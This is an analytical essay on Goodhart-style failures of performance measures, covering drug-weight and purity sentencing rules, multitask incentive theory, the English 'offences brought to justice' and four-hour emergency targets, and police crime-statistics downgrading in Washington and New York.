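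Sentencing by weight can also be defended without reference to rank. In 1991 the Supreme Court said the 1986 penalties were meant to punish "large-volume drug traffickers at any level". On that view, a courier with 40 kilograms deserves more punishment than one with 400 grams because the larger load can kill more people. The Justice Department estimates that 2 milligrams of fentanyl can be fatal and that 36 kilograms therefore contains 18 million potentially lethal doses. But that calculation assumes the whole load is pure. The table counts the weight of the entire mixture, so a heavily diluted kilogram gets the same level as a pure one despite containing far fewer doses.

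The penalties for different drugs do not follow the number of overdoses either. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's study of federal trafficking cases from fiscal 2019 to 2023, fentanyl was involved in 80 per cent of the overdoses found and methamphetamine in 1 per cent. Yet in fiscal 2024 the average sentence was 76 months for fentanyl and 96 for methamphetamine, according to the Commission's *Federal Sentencing Snapshot*. Overdoses are only one of the harms of a drug, but the Department's argument for weight relies on them. Weight is a fairly good way to compare the harm of two loads of the same drug at the same strength, but it is a poor guide to the rank of the person carrying them.

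### Purity and the methamphetamine rules

For methamphetamine, the law counts purity as well as weight. One gram of the pure drug is treated the same as ten grams of a mixture, so a defendant reaches level 38 with 4.5 kilograms of pure methamphetamine or 45 kilograms of a mixture. When Congress created this distinction in 1988, the drug was rarely more than 50 per cent pure, and officials took high purity as a sign that someone was close to the source, because dealers further down the chain had usually diluted it.

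The purity of methamphetamine no longer indicates a person's rank in the drug trade. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) reports an average purity of 95.2 per cent for high-level suppliers and 93.3 per cent for employees of drug organisations. Even the drugs that courts classed as a mixture averaged 91 per cent. Couriers made up 31.3 per cent of the people sentenced for pure methamphetamine but only 13.5 per cent of those sentenced for a mixture, so the harsher rule for the pure drug falls more often on a low-ranking group.

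The drug's purity changed while the sentencing rules stayed the same. Goodhart's law does not explain this failure well, since nothing suggests that traffickers made their product purer because of the rules. A proxy can lose its meaning even when no one tries to influence it, which is another reason officials need to keep checking it against what it is meant to measure.

Because nearly all methamphetamine is now pure, the base level often depends on whether anyone tests it. Five kilograms of powder at 93 per cent purity contains 4.65 kilograms of methamphetamine, which gives a base level of 38 if a laboratory establishes the purity. Without a test, the judge treats the powder as a mixture and the base level is 34. In fiscal 2022 the share of cases with a purity test ranged from 50 per cent in one federal circuit to 100 per cent in another, and tests were more common in border districts. Two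 people with identical packages can therefore start four levels apart, which weakens the claim that judges using the table treat like cases alike.

Both conservatives and campaigners against imprisonment have criticized the purity rule. Right On Crime, a conservative group, has urged the U.S. Sentencing Commission to stop using purity as a proxy for culpability. Carlton Reeves, the federal judge who chairs the Commission, had held in one of his own cases that the rule no longer had any meaning. Deciding what should replace it was harder. In December 2025 the Commission proposed either a single set of weights for all methamphetamine or a choice between the existing sets according to the defendant's conduct. A single set could be lenient or severe, depending on the weights chosen. The Commission estimated that using the weights for pure methamphetamine would have lengthened the sentences of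 about 2,600 people from an average of 87 months to 128.

The Justice Department had said a year earlier that it understood the wish to drop the distinction, but that Congress should change the statute first. Otherwise, the guidelines and the mandatory minimums would use different rules.

The Commission made no change. The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) records that it adopted seven amendments on 16 April 2026, and that the only one devoted to drug offences dealt with fentanyl-related substances. The commissioners did not vote on methamphetamine and did not explain why. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) lists a general evaluation of the guidelines among the plans for the following year, but no specific item on purity or drug weight.

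### Whether anyone builds up the weight

The losses described so far are all losses by reduction. There may also be loss by optimisation, because police and prosecutors have reasons to increase the weight. A heavier weight means a longer possible sentence, which gives the defendant more reason to plead guilty or give evidence against others.

Undercover officers can also increase the weight used at sentencing, because the guideline adds together the amounts from related sales. An officer who buys 15 grams of fentanyl on three occasions has evidence of 45 grams, which is enough for level 24, although no single purchase would be. The officer may have a good reason to keep buying, such as finding the supplier, but the court record will look the same with or without one.

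The clearest evidence that recorded drug weights are influenced by sentencing thresholds comes from crack cocaine cases. In 2010 Congress raised the amount that triggers the ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. The economist Cody Tuttle found that cases recorded at 280 to 290 grams then became much more common, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. He traced the increase to the decisions of a minority of prosecutors. The share of such cases fell after 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that a jury must find any fact that raises a mandatory minimum. Recorded weight is evidently easier to adjust than defenders of weight-based sentencing imply, though a stricter standard of proof makes adjusting it harder.

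There is much less evidence about undercover officers. Until 2025 the guideline contained a note on *reverse stings*, operations in which a government agent sells drugs to a suspect. If the agent had charged so far below the market price that the suspect bought much more than he could otherwise have afforded, the judge could consider a lower sentence. The Commission removed the note along with its other guidance of this kind. The note shows that the Commission thought agents could inflate the quantity, but it doesn't show how often they did. The differences in purity testing don't prove intent either, because laboratories near the border may have more capacity or different routines.

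Traffickers can also respond to the table. An organiser who pays couriers to carry the drugs is less likely to be in the lorry when the police stop it, and prosecutors then have to prove his connection to the load. The courier's connection is easy to prove because the drugs are in his vehicle.

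## How effort moves from what is unmeasured to what is counted

A prosecutor usually needs less work to convict a courier than to convict the organiser who hired him, but an office that counts convictions counts each as one. A prosecutor with a fixed number of hours may therefore put off the organiser's case. Economists call this the *multitask problem*. When an employer wants someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

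### When a fixed wage is the best incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Most earlier models treated a job as a single task, with the employer balancing the extra effort people make when pay depends on results against their exposure to bad luck. That reasoning could not explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even where the employer has a good, objective measure of output.

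Holmstrom and Milgrom looked for the explanation in work that the employer cannot measure. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking well.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school gains a benefit B from both, and the teacher bears a cost C. The school sees only a test result, which equals t₁ plus random error, and has no measure of t₂. It pays the teacher a salary plus a bonus of α for each point on the test.

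The model also assumes that people do not dislike all work. A teacher on a fixed salary will willingly work up to some limit, and within that limit will divide the time as the school asks. The best bonus is then:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes away from higher-order thinking for each unit that a bonus adds to basic skills. In the second bracket, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the size of the random error, so the bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier, as in the older models. The first bracket, which is the new result, subtracts what the school loses on the unmeasured task from what it gains on the measured one.

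Suppose that, at the effort a fixed salary produces, an extra unit of basic skills is worth 3 to the school and an extra unit of higher-order thinking is worth 5. If each unit added to basic skills takes 0.2 units from higher-order thinking, the first bracket is 3 − 1 = 2, and some bonus is worth paying. If it takes 0.6 units, the bracket is 3 − 3 = 0, and the best bonus is zero even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. Work on one task can also make the other easier, for instance if preparing one kind of lesson helps the teacher prepare the other kind. C₁₂ is then negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

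Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. The builder minds an hour of work equally, whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to spend every hour on punctuality, because an hour of care earns nothing extra. A penalty for punctuality would make the builder ignore it and do less work overall. The owner does best to pay a fixed wage and ask for a sensible mix of punctuality and care, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

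This result relies on strong assumptions. Real builders take some pride in their work and cannot switch attention between tasks so freely, so a small bonus would not usually make them abandon the unmeasured task altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that fits the theory: McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive based on profit or sales. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might let the building or the service decline. But the companies chose which restaurants to franchise, so the comparison is not a clean test.

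### Ten hours divided between two tasks

A small example shows how quickly the loss can grow. A police officer has ten hours to divide between preparing cases and getting to know a neighbourhood. Each task is worth little without the other, because cases depend on witnesses, and residents lose patience with an officer who never solves anything. Let a be the hours spent on cases and b the hours spent in the neighbourhood, with the value of the work given by:

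V = √(a × b)

The police chief can count only the hours spent on cases, so the measure M equals a.

| Hours on cases (M) | Hours in the neighbourhood | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the officer splits the time evenly, as the chief asks, and V is 5. If the chief starts to pay for each hour spent on cases, an officer who cares only about money spends all ten hours on them, so M doubles and V falls to zero. An officer who also cares about the neighbourhood might spend two hours on it. M would then be 60 per cent higher than under the fixed wage, and V 20 per cent lower.

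Bonuses may also persuade people to work longer. But if the officer spends only two hours on the neighbourhood, they must work 14.5 hours instead of 10 to bring V back to 5.

A weak bonus can still be worthwhile. Moving the first hour from the neighbourhood to cases lowers V by only 2 per cent, and if the bonus also leads the officer to work an eleventh hour, with seven on cases and four in the neighbourhood, V rises to 5.3. The loss also depends on whether one task can make up for the other. If V were the average of a and b, it would be 5 in every row of the table, so the bonus would do no harm.

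### Baker's account of distortion

The chief's measure in this example records one task perfectly and the other not at all. Many real measures respond to everything a worker does, but in the wrong proportions. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is how much luck moves the measure, and distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what raises value.

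Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a short version of Baker's model. A worker can take two actions, a₁ and a₂. Leaving luck aside:

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The f's state how much each action adds to value, and the g's how much it adds to the measure. If the worker does not mind risk and each action becomes steadily more tiring, the best bonus for each unit of M is:

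b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose a police force can put effort into investigating burglaries or formally processing minor offences. A unit of effort on burglaries is worth 4 and adds 1 to the force's count of solved cases, while a unit on minor offences is worth 1 and adds 5. The best bonus per counted case is 9 ÷ 26, or about 0.35. The officer responds by putting five times as much effort into minor offences as into burglaries, when the public would prefer four times as much into burglaries as into minor offences. Even with this bonus, the force gets only 18 per cent of the net benefit it could have had by rewarding value directly.

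Now suppose that processing a minor offence does slight harm and is worth −1 instead of 1. The top of the fraction becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and no positive bonus is worth paying. In Braganza's picture of the proxy and the goal as two directions, the angle between them is now more than 90 degrees. In Gibbons's version, doing more of one action does not leave the officer less time for the other, so the whole loss comes from the wrong weights.

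A distorted measure can correlate closely with what an employer values in past data. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can still raise them by neglecting the long term. To judge a measure, an employer has to ask what people would do to raise it, and can't learn that from a correlation in the years before anyone was paid for it.

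Distortion is small in some jobs. Gibbons mentions a company that fitted car windscreens, where output rose after it replaced salaries with payment for each piece of work. The American retailer Sears, however, paid its mechanics according to the profits on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

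### A target for offences brought to justice

In 2002 the British government gave police forces and other criminal justice agencies in England and Wales a target for the number of "offences brought to justice". Ministers wanted to narrow what they called the justice gap, the difference between the number of crimes the police recorded and the number for which someone faced a formal consequence. *An analysis of trends in first time entrants* (Sutherland, Disley and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Ministry of Justice, describes the target as a rise from 1.03 million offences in 2002/03 to 1.25 million in 2007/08.

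An offence could count without a conviction. The police could charge a suspect or have them summoned to court, but they could also issue a caution, a cannabis warning or a penalty notice for disorder. For a child, they could give a reprimand or a final warning, both formal verbal cautions from a police officer. Each added one to the total, whether the offence was burglary or breaking a window.

The police had several reasons to pursue minor offences by children. Sutherland and colleagues report critics' point that young people tend to offend in public places such as city centres, where the police can easily detect them. A reprimand also required no trial. Suppose a detective spends 30 hours on each burglary and one in three ends in a charge, while an officer needs 3 hours to catch and reprimand a 13-year-old who has broken a window. In 90 hours, the force can add either one burglary or 30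 broken windows to its count, on average.

Tim Bateman, who worked on youth crime policy at the charity Nacro, argued in Children & Young People Now's *Are police picking on young people to meet targets?* that a force could improve its total only with cases it might previously have handled informally. The police would charge an adult burglar with a long record whether or not they had a target. The extra cases were mostly minor offences by people with no record, such as children, and especially girls. An officer who would once have taken a 12-year-old shoplifter home to her parents could add to the total by reprimanding her instead.

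The police passed the target early. Bateman (2008), in *Target practice*, puts the count at 1.434 million in the year to June 2007. But they had not become better at finding out who committed crimes. Between 2002/03 and 2006/07, the share of recorded violent offences that they solved fell from 54 to 51 per cent, while the share that ended in a formal sanction rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The share solved without a sanction therefore fell from 18 to 5 per cent. Officers were dropping far fewer cases on the ground that going ahead would serve no useful purpose.

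Bateman reasoned that if the police were formally processing cases they had previously let go, the official figures should also show larger increases for children than for adults, for younger children than for older ones, for minor offences than for serious ones, and for girls than for boys. The figures matched on every point. Between 2003 and 2006, for example, less serious offences attributed to children rose by 39 per cent and more serious ones by 19 per cent, while the figures for people aged 18 to 20 stayed fairly level.

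Newspapers attributed the rise in girls' offences to drinking and a "ladette" culture. But surveys in which young people reported their own offending showed no increase between 2003 and 2005. These surveys have faults, but they do not depend on whether an officer decides to issue a reprimand. Bateman criticised the target and his employer campaigned on the issue, but most of his evidence came from the government's own statistics.

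### First-time entrants

The clearest record of the change is the number of *first-time entrants*, children aged 10 to 17 in England and Wales who receive their first reprimand, warning, caution or conviction. According to Sutherland and colleagues, the number peaked at 110,784 in 2006/07 and fell to 20,544 in 2014/15, a drop of 81 per cent.

Sutherland and colleagues also extracted the records of every first-time entrant over ten years from the national police database. (Its annual totals differ slightly from the published ones, because the police keep updating the database.)

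| First offence | 2003/04 | 2006/07 | 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor non-motoring offences | 30,838 | 44,834 | 10,410 |
| Theft and handling stolen goods | 26,232 | 33,571 | 5,856 |
| Burglary | 3,807 | 4,187 | 1,292 |
| Robbery | 824 | 1,426 | 1,096 |
| All first-time entrants | 88,448 | 110,813 | 27,862 |

Minor offences and theft account for 95 per cent of the increase up to 2006/07. After the peak, the number of children entering the system for theft fell by 83 per cent, but the number entering for robbery fell by only 23 per cent. This is what one would expect if the main change was in how the police used their discretion, since they have much less of it in robbery cases. The earlier rise for robbery, from 824 to 1,426, fits this explanation less well, although the numbers are small.

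As the number of first-time entrants fell, the children who remained were older and had committed more serious offences. The share who were girls fell from 32 per cent in 2007/08 to 24 per cent in 2012/13. Their average age rose from 14.6 in 2003/04 to 15.1 in 2012/13. In 2003/04, courts convicted 10 per cent of first-time entrants, and the police dealt with the rest. By 2011/12, the courts' share had doubled.

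The share of first-time entrants to the youth justice system who committed another proven offence within a year fell between 2006 and 2009, then rose from 20 to 24 per cent by 2011. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the police had brought in many children who were unlikely to offend again. If so, an official who judged the system by its reoffending rate would have seen an improvement while the police were bringing in children who did not need to be there.

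The government revised the target in April 2008 to concentrate on more serious offences, and abolished it in May 2010. The number of first-time entrants has continued to fall. The Youth Justice Board's *Youth Justice Statistics* (2026) reports just over 8,100 in the year to December 2024, the lowest on record. Courts sentenced 59 per cent of these children, compared with 28 per cent ten years earlier.

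### How much the target explains

Ministers rejected the criticism while the target was in force. Baroness Scotland, the minister for criminal justice, told a conference that the target "has been a success" and was not to blame for the number of young people arrested for minor crimes, according to Children & Young People Now's *Government defends justice target despite service criticism*. The police did bring many more offences to justice, as the government defined it, but this increase cannot settle the dispute because both sides expected it.

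Sutherland and colleagues could not prove that the target caused the increase in first-time entrants. The target applied to the whole country at once, so they had no similar area without it for comparison, and they found little information on how each force had pursued it. But they struggled to find anything else that could have produced such a large change so quickly. Surveys showed no matching rise in crime. Arrests of children, which had been falling, rose between 2002/03 and 2006/07.

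Differences between forces also suggest that police practice mattered a great deal. In 2004 Northumbria had 305 first-time entrants per 100,000 inhabitants and Northamptonshire had 71. By 2012 the rates were 53 and 59. Crime levels differ between areas, but children in Northumbria are unlikely to have offended four times as much as those in Northamptonshire in 2004 and slightly less in 2012.

The revision of the target is a weaker explanation for the fall. The highest quarterly figure, 28,697, came in April to June 2007, almost a year before the revision. Sutherland and colleagues used a statistical method to find when the monthly trend changed, and one of the dates was November 2007, five months before the revision. Some forces may have known that a revision was coming and changed their practice in advance. The police had also already passed 1.25 million, so a force had less to gain from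 another reprimand, which may have contributed to the fall.

Other policies changed at about the same time. In 2008 the government launched a youth crime plan and set a new target to reduce the number of first-time entrants. In 2009 it introduced a scheme called triage in 69 police custody suites, where specialist youth workers helped officers steer children who had committed minor offences away from formal sanctions. The police also began to use *community resolutions*, informal agreements that can include an apology or repair of the damage and do not create a criminal record. These schemes came too late to start the fall, but they may well have prolonged it. Programmes for families and at-risk children had begun earlier, but Sutherland and colleagues judged them too small to explain a drop of this size.

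The new target also makes the later figures harder to interpret. Once officials wanted fewer first-time entrants, an officer could help meet the target by choosing a community resolution, which does not count as an entry. Some of the fall therefore reflects a change in what the police do with children after catching them. In the decade to the mid-2020s, first-time entrants fell by about 60 per cent, while arrests of children fell by 38 per cent. The change may be good for the children, since Sutherland and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal processing of minor offences can lead to more offending later.

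The evidence that the target drew more children into the system is therefore fairly strong, although circumstantial. There is less evidence that other police work suffered. Bateman reports that a 2008 government review of policing criticised the target for diverting resources from the offences that most worried the public, but neither Bateman nor Sutherland and colleagues measured how many hours officers moved from one kind of work to another. Baker's account of distortion would predict that officers changed their decisions about children they had already caught, while Holmstrom and Milgrom's would predict that they spent less time on burglary. The figures show the first change more clearly than the second.

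### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English hospitals worked under a similar target in the same years. No patient was supposed to spend more than four hours in an emergency department, and in practice hospitals had to meet this limit for 98 per cent of patients. The pressure to do so was considerable. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe a system of "naming and shaming", in which each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services) received an annual public rating of zero to three stars. Some managers lost their jobs over long waits.

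A department could have met this target in harmful ways, such as moving staff from wards to the emergency department, discharging patients before they were ready, or keeping new arrivals outside in ambulances so that the clock started later. In the working paper *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2007) divided such damage into *effort substitution*, meaning less effort on whatever is unmeasured, and *gaming*, meaning steps that make the measured performance look better than it is.

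In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to look for the harmful effects that critics had predicted. They found no evidence of any of them, and waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, took a more critical view of targets across the English health service. They called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with the Soviet economy, which also succeeded at first. They argued that the system worked only if the measured part of a service could stand for the whole, and if faulty measurement and gaming did not matter. They examined reported successes alongside evidence of both problems. But when Bevan (2009) took part in a published debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, he answered no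 and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care.

Some of the best evidence on the four-hour target concerns deaths, which were not part of the target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied how emergency doctors responded to it. According to NBER's summary, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals cut waiting times and admitted more patients. Among the patients affected, deaths within 30 days fell by about 14 per cent and deaths within a year by about 3 per cent. The extra spending was about $43,000 per additional year of life, which the researchers considered good value.

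Admitting a patient stops the clock, so the extra admissions could have been a way of meeting the target without helping anyone. Gruber and colleagues report in a VoxEU column that deaths fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most, and that larger increases in admissions were not associated with larger falls in deaths. They warn that this comparison does not prove causation, but it suggests that patients benefited from faster care. If so, a crude limit worked better than letting doctors decide how long each patient should wait.

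Other evidence on hospital waiting times is less favourable. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from OHE, a British health economics research body, describes a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with higher readmission rates. Hospitals that are nearly full may discharge some patients too early to make room for others. The comparison does not establish this, because trusts with short waits may differ in other ways, such as how ill their patients are. But Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect unmeasured results such as readmission to get worse.

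### Why the two targets had different effects

Waiting is itself bad for emergency patients, and the quickest way to shorten the wait is often to examine and treat them sooner. In Baker's terms, the actions that improve the measure are close to those that raise value. Formally sanctioning a child for breaking a window is much less closely connected to public safety, and it may make the child more likely to offend later.

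The police could also improve their figures by finding extra simple cases much more easily than hospitals could. Their target was a count, and officers could add to it by formally processing incidents they would once have dealt with informally. The hospital target was a share of the patients who arrived, and a hospital has little control over who falls ill.

Money may also have mattered. The police officer in the example can spend more time on cases only by spending less in the neighbourhood or working longer hours. The hospital policy raised spending, so at least some of the extra care for emergency patients did not have to be taken from other patients. Hospitals that had to meet the same target within a fixed budget might have done more harm elsewhere.

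The researchers also asked different questions. Kelman and Friedman tested whether one target had particular side effects in one type of department over three years. Bevan and Hood examined a system of targets, including how its figures could mislead. The system could have produced both gaming in some places and a real improvement in emergency care overall.

A study may also find no evidence of a problem because its data are incomplete or wrong. Hospital statistics may not show that a nurse spent less time with a frightened patient, and a trust whose staff record waiting times could falsify them. Misreporting whether a patient was alive 30 days later is much harder, so the fall in deaths is better evidence that the target did some good than the fall in recorded waits.

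## How recorded figures stop describing the world

A hospital that has to meet a target for waiting times also employs the people who record them. Police chiefs are in the same position, because most of what the public knows about crime comes from reports their officers write. A crime figure that has become a target can lose its meaning because officers misreport what happened. This can also happen when officers record everything honestly but use the figure to decide where to patrol, and so keep finding crime where they found it before.

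### Clearance rates and confessions

When Campbell set out his law in 1976, one of his police examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Suppose a force receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20 of them. If officers record every complaint, the clearance rate is 20 per cent. If they leave 20 of the unsolved complaints unrecorded, or wait to record them until they have a suspect, the rate rises to 25 per cent. Campbell noted that this is hard to check because nobody else keeps a list of the complaints.

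He also described a method that uses plea bargaining, which he took from Jerome Skolnick's research in the 1960s. A burglar caught in the act agrees to confess to 15 old burglaries as well. The force has now solved 35 of its 100 cases, and the burglar gets a lighter sentence in return. The more burglaries he admits, the better the deal, and Skolnick believed that burglars often confessed to crimes they had not committed. The police then have no reason to look for the people who did commit them.

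### Thefts worth 49 dollars

Campbell's other police example came from Washington, D.C. In his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon proposed using the capital, which the federal government ran directly, as a national laboratory for fighting crime. Recorded serious crime there fell from 62,229 offences in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. In the first half of 1971 it was 17 per cent lower than in the same period of 1970.

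These totals came from an index of seven crimes that the FBI publicised. The index included a theft only if the goods were worth at least $50, and the police decided what they were worth, usually without being able to see them. A newspaper reporter, Patrick Collins, found thefts that the police had valued at roughly $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuing goods was difficult and that there had always been mistakes.

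In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens (1974) realised that the dispute depended on whether mistakes in recording crimes had become more common, since a constant error rate would not make crime appear to fall. They compared the months before and after August 1969, when Jerry Wilson became police chief. Wilson had reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime.

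From at least 1962, the numbers of thefts above and below $50 rose and fell together, with about 1.2 additional thefts below the line for each additional theft above it. This pattern ended after Wilson's appointment, when the figure fell to 0.3. Inflation should have pushed a growing share of thefts over the line, as it did in other large cities. In Washington the share grew until 1969, and then the trend broke sharply. Seidman and Couzens admitted that their data did not fully meet the assumptions of their statistical test, but the break is clear without the test.

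The police offered another explanation. Wilson had abolished the separate complaint books in which stations used to record petty thefts, so more of these thefts were now entering the official count. Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts of less than $5 from the figures and found virtually the same pattern.

An audit by the consulting firm Ernst & Ernst also supported them. It checked 440 thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65, and found 73 errors that changed how the crime was classified. Of these errors, 64 made the theft look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. Honest mistakes would probably have been more evenly divided. But the audit covered only one month before Wilson's appointment, so it could not show whether the errors had increased under him.

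Seidman and Couzens argued that the downgrading of thefts, and to a smaller extent of burglaries, explained at least part of the fall in recorded crime. Campbell went further and wrote that the main effect of Nixon's crackdown had been to corrupt the crime figures. Some of the improvement may have been real, because recorded car thefts, which did not depend on the $50 line, also fell, by 21 per cent, between the first halves of 1970 and 1971. The city had hired about 2,000 more police officers and greatly expanded treatment for drug addiction. Because the police had changed how they recorded crime at about the same time, nobody could tell how much these measures had achieved.

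The same pattern appeared in Baltimore and in five of the other cities that Seidman and Couzens examined. In 1973 the FBI began counting every theft in the index, whatever its value. Officers no longer had a reason to record a theft at $49, but the change made the index cruder, because the theft of a chocolate bar now counted as much as a murder.

### CompStat and the New York survey

In the early 1990s the New York City Police Department made crime figures part of its everyday management with a system called CompStat, in which senior officers question local commanders about the latest figures for their areas. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) lists CompStat's four principles: collect accurate and timely information, send officers quickly to where they are needed, use effective tactics,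 and follow up to hold commanders to account. Holding commanders to account can conflict with collecting accurate information, because the information comes from the commanders' own officers.

John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman of John Jay College surveyed about 400 retired commanders from the department. Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012) compares Eterno's account of New York to a scene from the television drama *The Wire* in which senior Baltimore officers tell subordinates to deflate the figures for serious crime or lose their jobs.

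Retired commanders are good witnesses in some respects, since they attended the meetings and no longer have a career to protect. But they were recalling events from years before, and some may have held grudges. A survey of this kind can show that commanders felt pressure to downgrade crimes, but not how many crimes they downgraded or how much of New York's recorded fall in crime was false.

### The Washington inquiry of 2025 and 2026

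Washington's police began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. They publish a daily count of nine categories of serious crime. Classifying an offence outside those categories keeps it out of the count, as valuing a theft at $49 once did.

In August 2025 President Donald Trump took control of Washington, D.C.'s police for a month, claiming that violent crime was getting worse. City officials said it was already falling. Trump alleged that the police had manipulated the figures to make the city look safer, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. Both sides therefore had a political interest in whether the figures were right.

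*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of putting heavy pressure on commanders to lower the published numbers. The staff interviewed eight of the city's current and suspended district commanders. Commanders said she humiliated people who brought bad figures to the daily briefing and wanted to hear about crimes in the nine categories before anyone entered them in the system. When one commander reported a shooting that hit nobody as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is in the public count, a superior called back and said it was endangerment with a firearm, which the count leaves out.

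That case also shows how hard downgrading is to prove, since a shot that misses may plausibly fit either offence. The committee's staff chose which parts of the interviews to publish and kept the commanders anonymous. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* responded by citing FBI data, emergency visits for firearm injuries and records from gunfire sensors. A police commander has much less influence over hospital visits than over how an assault is classified.

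Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for Washington, ran a separate investigation. Fields (2026) reports in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* that Pirro's office found the police had misclassified a significant number of cases in a way that made crime look lower. Neither her office nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges.

According to The Washington Times (2026), the police department's own 554-page investigation found that senior officials had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, and several police leaders blamed a "culture of fear" under Smith. Of the thirteen officers who faced possible dismissal, two had left by late July and eleven were still on leave.

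The city's inspector general published a report on 28 July 2026, at the mayor's request. Other investigators were already looking into the accusations, so the inspector general examined whether the department had the rules, systems and supervision to produce accurate figures. The inspection covered data from 2015 to 2025 and found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls. In 2013 the department had closed an independent unit that checked crime reports, and never replaced it. Its records system lacked basic limits on who could open and change a report. The division responsible for spotting internal risks had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting.

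The inspector general reported no fraud or intent, but this does not clear anyone, because the inspection was not designed to establish who had altered what, or why. The inspection does show that the weaknesses are older than the accusations against Smith, since the department closed its review unit long before she became chief. Without such a unit, honest mistakes and deliberate downgrades can both go unnoticed, and they are hard to tell apart years later.

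The findings don't show how inaccurate the city's crime trend was. Hundreds of altered reports would distort the trend only if they made up a noticeable share of all crimes and were more common in some years than in others. NOTUS reports that police officers and close observers generally believe the city has become much safer since 2023, and that homicides, which are hard to conceal, have fallen every year since then. This is good evidence that crime has fallen, but little evidence of how much robberies or assaults have fallen. Even homicide figures depend on definitions. For 2025 the city counted 126 homicides and the FBI counted 116, and the inspector general considers each figure correct under its own rules.

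The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, including a permanent review unit, but would not let the unit examine how emergency operators had first classified each call. Those operators work for a different agency, so their records are close to what Campbell said was missing, a list of complaints kept by someone other than the police.

### Why a higher cost can mean more misreporting

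Making a figure harder or riskier to falsify, through closer checks or harsher penalties, can lead to more falsification. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) shows this in a model with two players. An offender decides whether to commit a crime, and an enforcer, such as a police chief, decides how much effort to put into policing and what to report. The enforcer may misreport to influence what other people infer from the report. The same conditions can lead to more than one stable outcome, and the reports may understate or overstate crime.

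A simpler example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a city has 100 police districts, 50 of which have a quiet year. The council rewards commanders who report a quiet year, and the reward grows with its confidence that such reports are true, up to 48 points for a report it fully believes. The trouble and risk of falsifying a report are equivalent to losing 30 points.

Commanders who had a bad year will falsify their reports until the reward no longer exceeds the 30 points they lose by falsifying. This happens when 30 of them have done so. The council then receives 80 quiet reports, of which 50 are true, so each is worth 50/80 of 48 points, or 30. Suppose a new audit raises the loss from falsifying to 32 points.

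| | Before the audit | After, if crime stays the same | After, if crime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a quiet year | 50 | 50 | 64 |
| False reports of a quiet year | 30 | 25 | 32 |
| All reports of a quiet year | 80 | 75 | 96 |

If crime stays the same, the audit works as intended and the number of false reports falls to 25. But the council now has more confidence in quiet reports, so each one is worth 32 points, which gives commanders more reason to prevent crime. If their efforts raise the number of quiet districts to 64, the council has less reason to doubt any one report, and 32 commanders can falsify before doing so stops benefiting them. The city is then safer, but there are more false reports than before the audit.

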